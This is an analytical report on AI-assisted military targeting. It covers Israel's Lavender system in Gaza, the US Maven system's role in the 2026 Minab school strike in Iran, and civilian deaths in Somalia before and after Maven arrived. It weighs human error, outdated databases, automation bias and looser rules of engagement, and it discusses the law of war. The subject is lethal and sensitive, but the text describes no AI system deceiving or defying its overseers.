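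Even a strict limit could fail if the data were bad. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then typically assumed that the same share had left each building. In November 2023 the army bombed a house in a largely empty neighbourhood of Gaza City, where it said it was targeting a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war, but 52 were sheltering there that day, and at least 42 died. Kingsley calculates that officers using this method would have estimated only a handful of people in the house, so a limit of five might have allowed the strike. Eleven officers said that the army rarely tried to count the civilian dead after strikes, so it had little chance of discovering how wrong its estimates were.

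### Deference to a machine or permissive rules

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued early on that people's orders mattered most. "If things are going wrong, it's because human beings have the wrong rules," he told The National (2024), while warning against hasty conclusions. Of the two settings in dispute, the number of civilians an officer may endanger plainly belongs to the rules of engagement. The score at which Lavender nominates someone looks like a technical setting, but it belongs there too if a unit accepts it as positive identification.

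The evidence supports this reading better than automation bias as an explanation for the deaths of relatives and neighbours killed beside real fighters. The order that raised the casualty limit came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. It is less clear why the army killed men it had wrongly identified as fighters. A low score, hurried checks, bad phone data and too much trust in the sample could all have contributed to the same death.

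The testimony also bears on the argument that commanders treat numerical limits as permission. One officer said of the 20-death limit that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". The army says it assessed every strike individually, but no published record shows how often these assessments stopped a strike under the limit.

Permission to bomb any junior fighter at home was of little use unless the army knew who the fighters were and where they lived. Software helped the army apply the new rules on a large scale. Shereshevsky's argument about lawful strikes depends on whether a shortage of known targets limits an army's strikes. In Gaza it apparently did at first, since the air force used up much of its pre-war list within days. Lavender does not explain all the early bombing, however. The army said 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it hit in the first five days were "power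 targets", a category of high-rises and public buildings. The software probably increased the number of family homes the army bombed, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

Some units required an overheard conversation to verify a target and others only a listing, although they were fighting the same war with many of the same databases. If the army investigated a random sample of each group's strikes and found far fewer wrong identifications in the stricter units, their verification rule would be a likely cause. Similar error rates would suggest bad data that the extra check could not correct.

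### Why wary personnel might still approve strikes

In the "Black Box Warfare" experiments, Israeli personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI. This finding is compatible with quick approvals in Gaza, partly because commanders there may not have known when intelligence came from AI, and so could not have discounted it for that reason. The Post reported that an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that the reports for senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

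Participants in the experiments could also reject a strike without consequences, whereas the officers in Gaza describe superiors shouting for more targets and a procedure in which they had only one thing to check. Some officers may also have wanted revenge, a word two of them used about the mood after 7 October.

The six officers may not be typical, since people who speak to journalists often have strong views about what they saw. The larger experimental sample is better evidence of what Israeli personnel prefer when they have a free choice. The researchers could use their copy of the targeting interface to test how much that preference depends on the label, by showing some participants the source of each recommendation and hiding it from others.

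## The US Maven system in Somalia and Iran

American officials have said more in public about their targeting software than Israel's army has about its own, but they seldom disclose which strikes the software helped to plan. The largest known test of the Maven Smart System was the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Leaks from the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry give an unusually detailed account of a mistake in an operation that used Maven. An early version of the software arrived in Somalia in December 2017, and researchers have compared civilian deaths there before and after that date.

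### Maven in the war against Iran

Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven had fused sensor data, matched units to targets and proposed plans of attack in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, adds that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging items in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

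*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, cites a September Bloomberg report that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear whether "suggested" means that the software found new sites or that it picked and ranked sites analysts had listed years before. Albergotti's sources said that military AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed base would come from a list the United States had compiled over decades.

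A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each approval may have taken longer, because many officers can work at once and staff had probably prepared much of the list before the war. But Bloomberg reported that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

Officials have consistently said that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. He did not give the more informative details of how long each approval took or what evidence the approver saw.

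### How a school stayed on the target list

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, occupied a building that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis for Just Security, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016. A new fence cut the building off from the base, and its watchtowers disappeared. The public could now come in through three entrances, and the school had blue and pink walls and a playing field marked out on the tarmac. Satellite images in a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show a play area by 2017. The Guard Corps navy still used other buildings on the same block, so the old target entry was wrong only about the school building.

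The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to American commands, kept labelling the school as part of the base. According to Erfan's summary of a Bloomberg report, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database. The Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, also identified the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures. A source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that they never reached the database. This may be another account of the same episode.

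Central Command officers then reportedly created coordinates from the agency's entry without comparing it with current images. Military lawyers review such targets, but Orenstein notes that a lawyer who relied on the same old label would not have found the error. Albergotti writes that reviewers normally look at a planned target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new images, but military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. Bloomberg also reported that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the site, and that staff cuts had reduced Central Command's team of such officials from ten to one.

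Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, but does not say whether that platform was Maven.

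American officials put the start of the air strikes at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, according to Amnesty International. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Orenstein writes that the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. He counts three missiles, while Erfan counts two.

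The death toll is disputed. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen. The introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) gives 168 as the total for children and adults, so some accounts may have confused the two figures. An NPR article carried by WYSU (2026) reported at least 165 dead. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The lowest figure is from Iran Prism (2026), an anonymous website that accuses Iran of inflating casualties. It reports that the rights group Hengaw had confirmed only 58 deaths after three weeks of identifying victims by name. That count is a minimum and does not refute the higher totals, especially since Iran had shut down the internet and Amnesty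 could not speak directly to witnesses or families.

### An inquiry that nobody has published

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the American military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. According to ProPublica, President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that the attack was "done by Iran". Iranian state media later showed fragments of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was known to have in this war. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that American forces were responsible.

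A general from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version in April, which Central Command kept. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had also not ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the images and intelligence about a strike. One source called this "damage control". An American official said instead that the independent investigation was supposed to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

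Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers. Officers can't adjust how much they trust a database after an error unless someone explains what went wrong, and Cohen's sources said the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran to avoid similar mistakes.

The report was still unpublished in late October. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike had broken the law, but had to rely on evidence available to outsiders. The closest thing to an official admission was Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

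### Human error or too much reliance on software

In March, most officials who discussed the cause of the strike blamed people. Those who spoke to The New York Times (2026) thought it was probably an ordinary human error of war. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that analysts had put the base on a target list long before the war, then failed to notice new walls in satellite pictures or to record public information about the school. That information included a list of Iranian businesses that named the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can search far more material than people can.

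Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information in the files on possible targets, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon blames AI, goes beyond this account.

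The later sources probably knew more, since Semafor published only 18 days after the strike. But the two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the wrong label and left it uncorrected for years. Software may then have carried it into a strike plan faster than anyone could question it, which is how Woodcock and Dorsey describe AI's part. Orenstein, writing before Bloomberg's report, suggested that Maven might have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

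EconoTimes adds that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In the same article, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, says he believes a human made the final decision. These statements could both be true, and neither shows how much the recommendation mattered. If Maven only drew the site from the agency's database and placed it high on a list, the commander might have struck it anyway. But the software mattered a great deal if officers took the site's place on the list as a sign that it had been checked.

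The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are harder to reconcile because they suggest opposite mistakes. In Bloomberg's account, staff made an omission error by relying on an alert that never came. In CNN's account, senior commanders set aside alerts that did come, paying too little attention to what the software displayed. The accounts may concern different people or different alerts. A program that has a file's date can warn that the file is old without detecting that the building is now a school. An analyst might have waited for Maven to report a contradiction while a general dismissed a routine notice about dates.

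No published account gives the number of files that carried a date warning, which would help in judging how serious it was to ignore one. If 700 of 1,000 files had the warning, a commander who held back all those targets would have had to postpone most of the opening attack, and could not have told from the warning which few were dangerous. People also learn to click past a warning that appears on nearly every file, as they do with frequent false alarms in other systems. If only 20 files had the warning, ignoring it would look much worse.

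The strike might have gone the same way without Maven. Staff who built the list by hand from the same database would have copied the same wrong label, and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that planners can make such a mistake without AI. But staff working by hand would have had more time with each file, and US forces might have struck fewer targets on the first day. An error rate too small to notice in a list of 50 targets can produce several wrong buildings in a list of 1,000.

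In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that the fault lay in how the Pentagon chooses targets. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. She thinks AI can make this familiar problem worse, and that putting a human in the loop doesn't solve it because people defer to machines. Her example is the USS Vincennes, whose Aegis system she says mislabelled the airliner that the ship shot down, but the Navy's inquiry traced the label to the crew. The Minab strike still supports her broader argument, because people approved that strike without catching the error.

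### Whether the strike was lawful

Orenstein finds that the naval base was a lawful target and the school was not. American practice accepts a reasonable mistake made in good faith, so the question is whether it was reasonable to believe a label about ten years out of date.

He doubts that it was, since the base could not move and anyone could see the school's playground in unclassified satellite images. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in March, saying that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United States also chose when to begin its attack. If comparing one fixed target with a recent image took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 21 analysts. A command preparing for a major war could probably have found that many analysts.

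The wrong label also undermined the proportionality assessment. An officer who thought the building was an unoccupied part of a military base would expect few or no civilian deaths and judge the strike proportionate. Software that compared the expected deaths with a limit would have allowed it too. Some politicians called the strike a mistake, but Lawfare, a law and security publication, points out that failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could itself be a violation.

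Orenstein also wants investigators to find out whether anyone knew what the first missile had hit before the later ones struck, or whether a crew had programmed them all in advance. If nobody looked again between impacts, the force may have neglected its duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

Lawyers disagree more about whether the strike was a war crime. Orenstein thought a prosecution unlikely on the facts known in March, because the crime requires intent and nobody in the chain appeared to know the building was a school. EconoTimes reported that the UN mission later found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

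CNN's July report on the bypassed warnings, published after Orenstein's analysis, strengthens the case against the commanders. Ordering a strike despite knowing that the file is badly out of date looks reckless rather than just careless, and recklessness might be enough for some courts. But a general warning about old files is different from knowing that children were in this particular building, and no public evidence shows that any commander knew that.

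Some American arguments concern Iran's conduct instead. The introduction to Boothby's article asks why Iran put a school beside a military base, and Hegseth alleged in March that schools in Iran were being used for attacks. A government should keep civilians away from military sites where it can, but its failure to do so would not make a school a lawful target, though a school could become one if soldiers fired from it. However, accounts of the Pentagon inquiry attribute the Minab strike to old data, not to any military use of the school.

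The families may receive nothing, whatever the lawyers decide. Crootof notes that neither international nor American law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war, and that even a conviction would not guarantee compensation. She proposes a system that would pay victims without requiring proof of a crime, which would also give armed forces a reason to prevent accidents that no court would punish.

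### New checks at Central Command

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets and must follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

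These changes address the right problem. A search of public sources can turn up a school's website or business directory entry, information that the military database never had. Erfan quotes Palantir's description of the new functions, which includes finding "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This supports Albergotti's view that AI could have helped to prevent the strike. However, the new checks have yet to be shown to work, and neither account reports how many outdated files they catch or how many sound ones they wrongly flag.

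Two weaknesses remain. Pentagon officials say that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so if an analyst resolves an anomaly in Maven and nobody updates the central entry, the correction could be lost to other users, much as the 2019 note was. Officers may also come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound. Some Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven this way before it could flag anomalies, and they have more reason to do so now that it can.

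Central Command could test all this in an exercise whose target list includes former military buildings that are now schools or clinics. It could count how many of them the software flags and how many of the rest the staff find themselves. Repeating the exercise with the new checks switched off would show whether staff have stopped looking for such buildings.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

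Maven reached American special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Engineers had first trained this early version, which was for drone footage, on thousands of hours of video from Somalia. The December 2017 date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, uses that date to compare the periods before and after. The figures below come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is calculated from those figures.

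| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

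The second part of the increase is uncertain. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of the later ones is about 30. With numbers this small, the difference between 14 and 20 per cent could easily be due to chance. One or two very deadly strikes could also shift the average number of deaths.

The rules for strikes in Somalia had also changed. In March 2017 Trump allowed attacks on the armed group al-Shabaab within an "area of active hostilities". Before then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi names all these factors in her investigation, and any of them could have increased civilian harm even without new software.

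The timing suggests that the revised rules of engagement were a major cause of the extra strikes. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) reported that strikes were already increasing sharply in November 2017, the month before Maven arrived. The Guardian counted 34 in six months of the surge, at least twice the total for all of 2016. The Soufan Center, a security research group, puts the publicly reported total at 31 for 2017 and 45 for 2018, and links the faster pace to the revised rules. On those figures, the number of strikes had roughly doubled by the time Maven arrived and grew by a little under half in the following year.

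Maven could still have contributed to the later growth, since it was meant to help forces find more targets faster. As in Gaza, looser rules and faster target-finding may have strengthened each other, and comparing totals alone cannot separate their effects.

Airwars could better separate the effect of Maven from that of looser rules by splitting the earlier period at March 2017. From then until December, the rules were looser but Maven was not in use. If the share of strikes that harmed civilians jumped in those months and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. A further jump after December would strengthen the case that Maven played a part. However, the earlier months contain so few strikes that the answer might remain unclear.

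The death counts are also uncertain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 45 American air and drone strikes in 2018, which reportedly killed between two and eight civilians. Airwars' average for the two years after Maven's arrival is much higher, at about one death for every two strikes. The difference could come from a deadlier 2019, from strikes that only one group counted, or from different standards of evidence. Other countries were also bombing Somalia, and witnesses may not know whose aircraft dropped a bomb.

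It is also not known which strikes used the software, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi concedes that working out AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". He finds no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced civilian harm. That is a fair reply to a Palantir spokesperson who called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians, but the same data are too weak to show that Maven increased the harm.

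The early models performed poorly. According to Manson's book, they correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Engineers had trained them on terrain in Somalia, so they may have done better there. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are now old, and they measure how well the software recognised objects, not how often operators believed it when it was wrong.

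A strike in Syria links Maven more directly to civilian deaths. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha. Most surveillance focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

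If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and still helped to cause two civilian deaths. The software had not identified who was inside, and the commander had to judge that during a raid, with very little time. The detection would count as a success in a measure of the detector's accuracy.

Comparisons like the one for 2017 will be harder to make for the present campaign, because US Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. American forces carried out at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).
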